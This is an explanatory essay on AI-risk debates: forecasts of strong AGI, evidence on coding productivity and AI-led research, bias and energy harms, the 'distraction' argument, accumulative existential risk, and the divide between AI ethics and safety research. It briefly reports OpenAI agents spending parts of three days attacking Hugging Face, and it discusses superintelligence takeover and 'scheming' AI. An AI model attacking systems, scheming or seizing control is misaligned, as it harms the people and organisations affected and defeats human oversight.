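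Narayanan and Kapoor's best argument is that some precautions would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands, for example, might help contain a superintelligence, but would otherwise concentrate power for no benefit. They therefore prefer resilience, which means strengthening institutions and defences so that society can cope with many kinds of shock. This is a reasonable objection to drastic measures, but it doesn't justify ignoring a risk when precautions have few downsides. The two teams already agree on several such precautions, including protection for whistleblowers.

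### What both sides signed

In July 2025, members of both teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years. To their surprise, they found none, and in November they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

They agreed that AI will, broadly speaking, be a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, it wouldn't be a normal technology. They thought it probably wouldn't arrive before 2029. They called for independent audits and more openness from AI companies, and wanted governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They agreed that alignment is unsolved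 and that current AI shouldn't control critical systems.

They still disagreed about whether a company can build strong AGI in its laboratory. The three signatories from AI 2027 thought this would more likely than not happen within a decade, with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would require a long process of learning from real use, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

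Almost a year later, some of the shared predictions look too cautious. Both teams thought it possible that AI would match or beat expert humans on the main existing benchmarks, even ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028. GPT-6 Astra came close to that level on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, with the help of OpenAI's memory features. Both teams also expected AI to remain mostly a tool, unable to work on its own for long periods, until strong AGI arrived. That prediction is harder to defend after OpenAI's agents spent parts of three days attacking Hugging Face in July.

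The prediction that looks most doubtful is that AI still won't be able to discover new science independently in early 2029. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs that a computer can check. It warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. If the main results hold up, the prediction may already have failed for mathematics, depending on how much people contributed to the work.

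Evidence from the natural sciences is weaker than evidence from mathematics. Anthropic said in September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, but a group in Copenhagen told *The New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. The difference between the fields fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, since a mathematician can check a proof without a laboratory.

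Other predictions are still unresolved. None of the signatories would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

### Code, companies and jobs

Programmers adopted generative AI early, so they are a good group to study for its effects. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

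That trial was small, and its tools are now old. In February 2026, METR reported a follow-up with newer tools. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. Many developers kept tasks out of the experiment that they didn't want to do without AI, so the measured gains are probably too low.

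Alexander and his colleagues concluded optimistically from the first trial that if people adopt AI this fast when it slows them down, they will adopt useful AI even faster. They may be right, but the same result also means that adoption figures are weak evidence of benefits.

Even a real gain in coding may not produce much more software. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this if testing, review and finding users had become the bottleneck. The gap could also be a delay, with more releases still to come.

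Companies are adopting AI at a pace somewhere between the two views. On the same US Census question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. At that rate, half of all firms would be using it in a little under five years. That is fast for a new technology, but using AI for something is much easier than reorganising a business around it. McKinsey's August 2026 survey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

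*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) described an American economy that looked ordinary as a whole in May 2026, with average growth and unemployment below 5%. Radiologists' jobs and wages were still rising, and Narayanan cites a projection that the profession will grow for decades. He doubts that any known skill at which radiologists outperform AI explains this, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

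In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. If AI is the cause, it has affected the labour market within four years of ChatGPT's release, which is quick compared with electricity. But normal technologies also destroy some jobs, so the result alone doesn't favour AI 2027.

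### Who leads AI research?

AI 2027's fast timeline depends on AI companies using AI to speed up their own research. Anthropic says Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this figure, so outsiders should treat it cautiously.

Taken at face value, the figures show a rapid rise in the share but still imply a modest speed-up. Even if the work Claude led had taken no time, the formula above gives 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35 times the old speed. If the share kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it would pass 80% in about September 2027, though two readings are too few to establish a trend.

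OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. In July, Kirgis and colleagues independently tested a similar ability by giving Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. So far, AI seems much better at carrying out research than at judging what is worth concluding, which is roughly what Kokotajlo and Lifland expected at this stage.

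### What would favour each view

General economic statistics probably won't settle the argument soon, because both teams expected early 2029 to look much like 2025. The pace of AI research should provide earlier evidence of which team is right. If AI comes to lead most of the research and models improve several times faster, AI 2027's central mechanism is working. If AI leads more than 80% or 90% of the research and models improve no faster than before, the bottlenecks are stronger than the AI 2027 team believe. Epoch's Capabilities Index has risen steadily since 2024, with no sign yet of a research explosion.

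A second test is whether skills learned in the laboratory carry over to messy work. If a model could take over an unfamiliar office job within days, including the unwritten parts, without the employer reorganising anything, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis. Their thesis would gain support if each industry needed years of trial and error even after models had passed every test of the relevant skills. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

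Companies' behaviour will also be informative. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to keep people in charge of AI, because poorly controlled systems make expensive mistakes. If companies instead let AI run important operations with little supervision, and competitors feel obliged to copy them, the most eager users will determine how quickly AI is adopted.

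## Present harms, and whether warnings about the future distract from them

Some AI systems already treat people unfairly, and data centres already use a great deal of electricity. Long-term-risk advocates, accelerationists and critics can agree on the facts about both and still disagree about what kind of problem each one is.

### The hospital algorithm

One of the best-studied cases of bias is older than ChatGPT and involves no generated text. American hospitals used software to choose patients for extra care, and in 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* that it underestimated how ill Black patients were. The software used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of illness, but hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

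A long-term-risk advocate would see the same kind of failure here as in the tomato-watering agent with a bucket on its head. The developers wanted to find sick people, but they set a target that was easier to measure, and the software met it. Such advocates regard bias as an early alignment failure, and argue that people who can't yet give a hospital program the right goal shouldn't expect to control something far more capable. The description fits well, but people chose the hospital program's target and could read it, whereas alignment researchers worry most about goals that a system picks up in training and nobody can inspect.

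Accelerationists write much less about bias than about delay. They generally argue that technology improves as people use it and engineers fix what goes wrong, which suggests that bias can be fixed too. The hospital software supports this view. When the researchers and the developer changed what it predicted, the bias fell by 84%, and retraining thousands of prejudiced clerks would probably have taken much longer.

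Companies also have commercial reasons to address present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites Google, which took Gemini's image generator offline in early 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called them "unacceptable". The fault came from an earlier fix, in which Google had tuned the model to show a range of people. The model then drew Nazi soldiers of several races. Engineers can adjust how often a model draws people of each race, but they still have to decide which requests call for a range.

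Critics would ask why hospitals had spent less on Black patients. New software doesn't change that, and the developer, rather than the patients, still chooses its target. In some cases a repair could even make things worse. Face-matching software that works equally well on every race is a better tool for police who want to track protesters. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) describes a wider outlook behind such arguments, which holds that risk is part of politics and power relations and that choosing which risk to discuss already favours somebody.

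The repair would still have got more sick people the care they needed, though the critics are right that it did not change the hospitals' unequal spending. The three accounts disagree less about whether to make the repair than about what should come next: better methods for specifying goals, faster deployment, or a right for patients and regulators to inspect and refuse the software. These sometimes compete for the same effort. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and abuse from training data, which is a priority on some views of present harm but ineffective on some views of existential risk.

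### One prompt, or all the data centres

Arguments about energy often turn on which number someone quotes.

| Scale | Electricity | What it suggests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One median text prompt to Gemini (Google's figure, August 2025) | 0.24 watt-hours | Personal use is trivial | Training, video, and agents that run for hours |
| All data centres in 2025 | 485 terawatt-hours | The industry uses about as much as Germany | Much of this isn't AI |
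| All data centres in 2030 (a 2025 projection by the International Energy Agency) | About 945 terawatt-hours | Use will nearly double in five years | How clean the electricity will be |

Someone who sends 50 median prompts a day uses 12 watt-hours, enough to run a two-kilowatt kettle for about 22 seconds, so nobody needs to feel guilty about asking a chatbot for a recipe. But this figure is a poor guide to the industry's electricity use. Ten billion such prompts a day would use 0.88 terawatt-hours a year, less than 0.2% of the electricity that data centres used in 2025. Data centres use the rest for other work, including training models, heavier uses of AI, streaming films and storing company records.

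Data centres use under 2% of the world's electricity, so their current consumption supports the critics less than it first appears to. The critics' best evidence is the projection, which implies growth of about 14% a year at a time when many governments are trying to cut emissions. The new data centres will also be concentrated in particular places, where they can strain the local grid.

Optimists answer that AI's benefits will justify its energy use. Demis Hassabis told the *Guardian* in August 2025 that AI systems would need a lot of energy, but that the benefits for the climate alone would far outweigh this. If the electricity in the 2030 projection produces 0.45 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, about the recent world average, the emissions come to roughly 425 million tonnes, or around 1% of the carbon dioxide the world now emits from energy. AI would offset these emissions if it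 cut other emissions by about 1%.

That doesn't seem far-fetched. But the emissions will happen whether or not the savings do, and carbon isn't the only harm. In AlgorithmWatch's position paper, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp ask what happens if AI-designed fusion power arrives too late, and whether it would do anything about water. A more efficient power grid on another continent doesn't help a town whose reservoir is low. The parrots paper's question about the Maldives was also about who bears the harm, which a favourable global total doesn't show.

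Long-term-risk advocates tend to treat energy as a real but smaller problem. Sætra and Danaher illustrate this with a risk matrix, a chart that companies use to sort dangers by likelihood and impact. They tentatively rate environmental damage from AI as highly likely but of medium or low impact compared with industries such as construction, and runaway AI as unlikely but enormous in impact. Loi and colleagues complain that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay by the longtermists William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, never mentions environmental damage from the race to AGI. Yet many long-term-risk advocates want a limit on the largest training runs, which would also save electricity, so they and critics of AI's energy use could support the same law for different reasons.

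### Three kinds of distraction

Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that Timnit Gebru's concerns were different from his and were not "existentially serious". Many critics think ranking harms this way is itself harmful. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, objected that research money and attention are limited. Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics, called the extinction statement regulatory interference. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about AI doomsday.

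Companies can also benefit from the claim that warnings about the future distract from present harms. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that current problems deserved full attention and that much of the talk about future AI was speculative. Meta was building very large models at the time, and rules aimed at them would have affected it directly.

"Distraction" could mean that the public worries less about present harms, that officials spend less time on them, or that money and talented people go elsewhere. These claims need different evidence, and any one could be true without the others.

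Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the usual distraction argument in two steps. First, talk of existential risk has four effects: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives who want to regulate themselves, company messages about the future, and laws about the future. Second, these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI, for example, rose nearly eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction.

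They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they allow that some distraction may occur. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, so a critic may want better evidence than their judgement. There is some better evidence on whether the public is distracted.

### What 10,800 people said

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so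 that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The doom headlines did make people more worried about doom. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. For the distraction claim, what matters is how the same headlines changed views of immediate harms:

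| Question about immediate harms | Month | Change after doom headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? (1–5) | February | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Can AI cause them? (1–5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Can AI cause them? (1–10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they? (1–10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely are they? (1–10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How great would the impact be? (1–10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
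| How great would the impact be? (1–10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if no headline changed anyone's mind, about three of 69 tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is statistically clear. The only decrease, 0.42 in May, is the largest change in the table and narrowly misses statistical significance. If the drop were real, it would be the distraction critics describe, because people would still expect immediate harms but think they matter less. The larger June study, which was partly meant to check the earlier results, did not reproduce it. June's unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.29 points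 either way, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. Still, "do not distract" in the paper's title is slightly stronger than its results section, which reports no consistent evidence of distraction.

The experiments have two other limits. Reading five headlines once is very different from following the news for three years. Ratings also don't force participants to choose between harms, since they can give every harm a nine, whereas a newspaper has limited space on its front page. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was careful to say that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

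Another study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), did make people choose. In October 2025, the researchers tested 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. The researchers then ranked the themes. Jobs came first and children also did very well. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth.

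Advocacy groups that want the public to demand rules on AI ran these tests. The authors come from the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they take the risk of extinction seriously. The result is more credible in one way because it is unwelcome to people who share their fears. But three messages are a small sample of a theme. A single line about an AI therapist sharply lowered the mental health average, and better-written messages about extinction might have been more effective.

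If people find extinction the least compelling message, it is unlikely to distract them from concerns about jobs and children. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigners talk about those subjects instead, to build support for rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. Campaigners motivated by fear of extinction would then be publicizing present harms, which is close to the opposite of distraction. A critic would still want to check whether the resulting bill addresses those harms, since a limit on training runs does little for a teenager whom a chatbot has already harmed.

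### Who sets the agenda

The critics' best reply is that survey respondents don't decide what governments and foundations work on. Trippenbach and colleagues' own paper partly supports this reply. They polled about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They also cite research showing that when the public gives an issue low priority, elites and institutions mostly decide the policy. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the Hoes and Gilardi result as evidence against distraction only in individuals, and leaves open what happens to official agendas, funding and expertise.

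Long-term-risk advocates gained access to officials. *Big bang, low bar* notes that existential risk had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the president's lectern in the European Parliament. Loi and colleagues trace one route. In 2022 a fellowship scheme run by Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich. Heinrich was later one of four senators who led the Senate's AI policy work through a series of "Insight Forums" between September and December 2023.

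That shows access, but it was a distraction only if other subjects got less attention as a result. One of the nine forums was about doomsday scenarios and alignment, while others covered work, elections, privacy and copyright. A fellow in the right office may have influenced what senators heard about catastrophe without taking time from the other subjects.

Swoboda and colleagues take much of their evidence from Grunewald (2023), who collected several indicators of whether present harms were getting less attention. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued after that spring's warnings about extinction, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned that talk of hypothetical harms diverts resources and legislative attention, called it "quite comprehensive". The British government's AI Safety Summit that November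 is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four discussions of risk concerned subjects linked to existential risk, and the fourth concerned democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international and national bodies were better placed to deal with present harms.

According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though the Lords didn't rule out a catastrophe. Their list of near-term security risks included cyber attacks, terrorist content and disinformation. The article objects that neither side of this debate describes the harms to poorer countries well, and gives the example of Kenya, which had misinformation wars before large language models existed.

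A later British decision may be the clearest case of an institution dropping work on a present harm. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute had begun amid alarm about the most advanced AI, and bias is one of the critics' main subjects. But the government also dropped the word "safety" and was turning towards national security and economic growth, so warnings about extinction explain the decision at most in part. Donald Trump's revocation of Biden's order also removed protections valued both by the critics and by those who warn about long-term risk, and most of the people who welcomed it were accelerationists.

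Some people concerned about long-term risk make the reverse complaint, that work on bias has made the word "safety" so unpopular with Trump's administration that officials won't listen to warnings about catastrophe. Either complaint could be true, but both sides have tended to offer very little evidence.

Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic, has withdrawn the claim that warnings about the future distract from present harms. When the Hoes and Gilardi study came out, he wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished between individual opinion and the coalitions that influence policy, and said the fear hadn't come true for either. In his view, the safety and ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other since Biden's order, though they were unwilling to work together. This is one expert's reading of events, but he had no obvious reason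 to concede the point.

### Money that might have gone elsewhere

Funding is the hardest of the three to judge. Grunewald found that two well-known ethics organisations received larger grants after the warnings of spring 2023 than before. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 ($114,000 a year) and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023 (about $443,000 a year). Its support for Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

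Grunewald also compared Google searches and found that interest in existential risk had little measurable relation to interest in most ethics topics and advocates. It seemed to slightly reduce searches for copyright and to increase searches for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League. These estimates assume that nothing else links the trends, which Grunewald admits isn't accurate. Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to the long-term-risk side.

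Funding figures alone can't show whether warnings about extinction draw money away from work on present harms, because nobody can observe what funding would have been without those warnings. If ethics funding rises from $10 million to $15 million, a critic can say that it would otherwise have reached $20 million. It would help to have records of what funders considered and turned down, or of whether university departments that hired a safety researcher had planned to hire someone in ethics.

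It also matters where the money would have gone instead. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, far more than the grants above. But Open Philanthropy came out of effective altruism and might otherwise have spent the money on malaria nets, in which case AI ethics lost nothing. A university with a single post to fill faces a much more direct trade-off between the two fields. The same question applies to talent, on which there is even less evidence. A graduate who goes into alignment research may have turned down a job in AI ethics, or one at an advertising company.

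Besides budgets, Loi and colleagues object to how longtermists weigh harms. In their position paper of September 2025, they accept that work on present accountability and on long-term safety could help each other in theory. They argue that this breaks down once longtermists multiply a small chance of extinction by an almost endless future, because no present harm can compete with the result. They say one framework "is designed to override the other". They would rather start from people's rights, use impact assessments that include the affected communities, and investigate data centres, working conditions and discrimination.

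They are right about anyone who puts every decision into that one sum. But most officials answer to voters, who would remove them for doing so, and many people who fear AI consider only people alive today. The override comes from one moral theory, and its effect on spending depends on how many funders apply that theory fully. Grunewald came to think that the argument over distraction was itself a distraction. If the two sides agreed on how large each risk was, they would mostly agree on how much attention it deserved.

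### Collapse by degrees

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) tries to remove the conflict between concern about present harms and concern about existential risk by questioning the line between them. She calls the usual picture of an AI catastrophe "decisive" because a single event, such as a superintelligence seizing control, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Toby Ord builds this into his definition of existential catastrophe, which he describes as a decisive moment rather than several bad events that add up.

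In her accumulative alternative, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change is similar, because individually negligible emissions add up to a significant total.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a 2040 scenario she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, household devices are easy to hijack, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. None of these would end civilisation alone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack brings down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments can't restore order because nobody trusts official information any more. Regional conflicts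 grow into larger wars.

She uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another, to explain how the two paths differ. On the decisive path, one source of disruption reaches everything quickly and nothing contains it. On the accumulative path, many AI systems each disturb one part of society, and the disturbances reinforce one another. In the 2040 scenario, the blackout does so much damage partly because the markets were already unstable, and the riots last partly because people had already stopped trusting the news.

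One objection is that people have recovered from the collapse of earlier civilisations. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier one, as Covid-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted the global economy. But most economies recovered from Covid, and vaccines spread through the same connections as the virus. Interconnection better explains how a disaster could become global than why the damage would be permanent.

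Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that the model is too complicated to predict anything. She answers that complexity is an advantage because it gives people reason to monitor how harms interact and to look for warning signs. That is a sensible research programme, but it doesn't yet answer the objection. Until someone can say how much erosion of trust is too much, almost any bad news fits the hypothesis. She acknowledges this gap and calls for clear thresholds and computer simulations.

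The two kinds of risk also need different institutions. For a decisive catastrophe, she proposes central control of the most advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. For an accumulative one, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. She recommends that governments do both, but they would still have to decide how much to spend on each, which again raises the question of how likely each kind of catastrophe is.

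Her distinction does change the argument for some harms, because it gives someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival a reason to care about deepfakes, mass surveillance and the security of power grids. The distraction claim is much weaker for these harms, since the same work addresses both present harm and long-term risk. Loi and colleagues describe a chain from human rights violations to a society that can't cooperate against any threat, which is an accumulative risk even though they don't call it one.

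Other harms don't fit so well, and Kasirzadeh says that not every social risk has existential implications. The hospital software denied sick people care, but it is hard to see how it brought civilisation closer to collapse. If present harms mattered only as steps towards catastrophe, a longtermist could reasonably give that software low priority. Most critics would disagree, because they think the hospital owed those patients fair treatment regardless of the effect on the long-term future.

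## How the AI ethics and AI safety research communities are divided

AI ethics and AI safety researchers often study the same systems, but they rarely write papers together and hardly ever discuss each other's work in print. Two studies have measured this gap, which is real but narrower than their headline figures suggest.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language technology, and AI ethics and safety. They drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "racial bias". They then used a language model to remove papers that matched a keyword but weren't mainly about either subject, which left 6,442.

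They scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the total number of keywords it matched. A paper that scored 1 was classed as pure safety, a paper that scored 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. They scored authors by combining their papers in the same way. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-author links joined people in the same field. If researchers ignored field when choosing co-authors, only about half of the links would do so.

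The figure is hard to reconcile with the study's own table, which classes 51% of those authors as mixed. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay within their field. For every 100 links between the fields, that implies 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, and

(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 0.831.

The 83.1% figure counts only two groups. Roytburg and Miller can't simply have left out the mixed authors, because a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together: any such paper would match at least one keyword, making one of them mixed. Roytburg and Miller apparently assigned each mixed author to the field that author leaned towards. If so, many of the people the figure counts have used the vocabulary of both fields.

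The method also creates some of the measured separation. The labels come from the same papers as the links, so two people who wrote all their papers together always get the same label. Stray keywords make the separation look smaller. "Testing" counts towards safety and "transparency" towards ethics, so a routine phrase can cause a specialist to be labelled a mixed author.

The claim about bridges between the fields is weaker. Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridging connections, but in their results they rank authors rather than papers. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers and found that the best-connected 5% of authors accounted for 88.1% of them. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5% still accounted for 86.4%, because prolific authors connect researchers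 regardless of field.

Better evidence comes from the share of researcher pairs connected by a chain of five links or fewer. This share is 16.9% for safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. It is 23.6% within safety but only 15.0% within ethics, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be that close to a given safety researcher than to a given colleague in ethics. The two communities look more like a tightly connected network overlapping with a loosely connected one than like two separate camps.

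### Who argues with whom

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined what papers discuss. Their 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES since 2018. Their 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, rated each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement is how directly a paper deals with the other field's positions, and integration is how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Ratings of 3 and 4 count as high, which gives four modes:

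| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Some researchers present both fields' concerns side by side without asking whether they conflict (compartmentalised coexistence). Others discuss the disagreements and look for joint work (critical bridging), and others try to discredit the other side (radical confrontation). Ethics researchers wrote 26 of the 32 confrontational papers. One of their arguments is that people who fear losing control of AI assume it works, when many systems in use don't.

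The model's ratings are rough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh rated 272 papers themselves and measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's explanations wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own ratings if persuaded, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. These higher figures aren't an independent check, because a fluent explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong rating.

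They also checked only 100 of the papers that the model had classified as disengaged. If the model misclassified just 2% of all such papers, another 67 would belong in the rarer modes, which now hold 163. The overall share of disengaged papers would barely change, but the count of 32 confrontational papers could be substantially wrong.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but their scales can't detect a refusal. A paper about spotting outliers in data gets the same low ratings whether its author is hostile to AI ethics or has never thought about it. Most of the gap is probably ordinary specialisation, since a paper on heart valves seldom discusses kidneys. Showing that 95.4% is unusually high would require making the same measurement on two neighbouring fields that get on well. Growth also makes specialisation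 easier. Roytburg and Miller counted 510 safety and ethics papers in 2020 and 1,871 in 2024, so each field now produces more than most people can read.

The hostility between the two communities occurs mostly outside research papers. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a doctoral thesis, describes arguments on social media and at conferences that sometimes ended in personal, very public confrontations. Neither of the two studies covers social media.

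Papers that engage with the other field tend to discuss whose values an AI system should follow. Around a third of both the bridging and the confrontational papers cover moral reasoning, compared with a tenth of the disengaged ones. Some bridging papers use safety methods to give a model particular values, while some confrontational papers argue that no one can combine people's conflicting values into a single target. Neither group includes a paper on making models robust against attack, which a fifth of the disengaged papers cover.

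### Training and standards of evidence

Johnson traces the split to a disagreement about what to study, and associates safety with functionalism and ethics with constructivism. Functionalists define intelligence by what a system does, so they test systems and compare scores. Constructivists hold that people build knowledge and meaning in a social setting, so they study that setting as well as the system. If a chatbot scored 90% on a test of common sense, a functionalist would want to know how other models scored, while a constructivist would ask whose idea of common sense the test used. Johnson complains that technical degrees seldom teach the constructivist approach.

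This explains a tendency, but many researchers don't fit it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that ethics researchers have done extensive mathematical work on the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Safety researchers also distrust tests, and some have warned that a tool for detecting whether a model is being truthful may really be detecting words like "not". Ethics researchers similarly point out that many benchmarks don't clearly define what they measure.

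The fields also differ in what evidence they can get. An ethics researcher can often audit a system that has already harmed someone. A safety researcher trying to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe has to rely on experiments, forecasts and arguments, which leave more room for interpretation. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes researchers who compare work on "scheming" AI (AI that secretly pursues its own goals) with the ape-language research of 50 years ago. They fear that a close-knit group of worried people will read too much into ambiguous behaviour. They take the danger seriously and want stricter experiments.

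Engineers, in turn, make what Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, that calls for justice or inclusion may be right but are too vague to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller think this argument and the distraction claim explain much of the separation they measured.

### Forums, journals and conferences

AI safety, unlike AI ethics, has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh. Safety researchers often publish preprints, or post on the forum LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Roytburg and Miller left preprints out of their study, so they missed much of the safety research.

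The main reason for avoiding conferences is that they are slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest ones take about three months, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Someone who expects AGI in two years has little patience for such delays. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape. The organisers of ICML, a big conference, have had to condemn reviewers who hand their reviewing to ChatGPT.

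Researchers who skip peer review miss criticism from strangers. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said safety researchers outside universities had told him they didn't publish at machine-learning conferences because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write that kind of paper, and were too busy. Specialists in language technology complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, keep reinventing existing methods because they ignore the usual conferences. The Alignment Forum admits people who have earned the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment isn't enough to get in.

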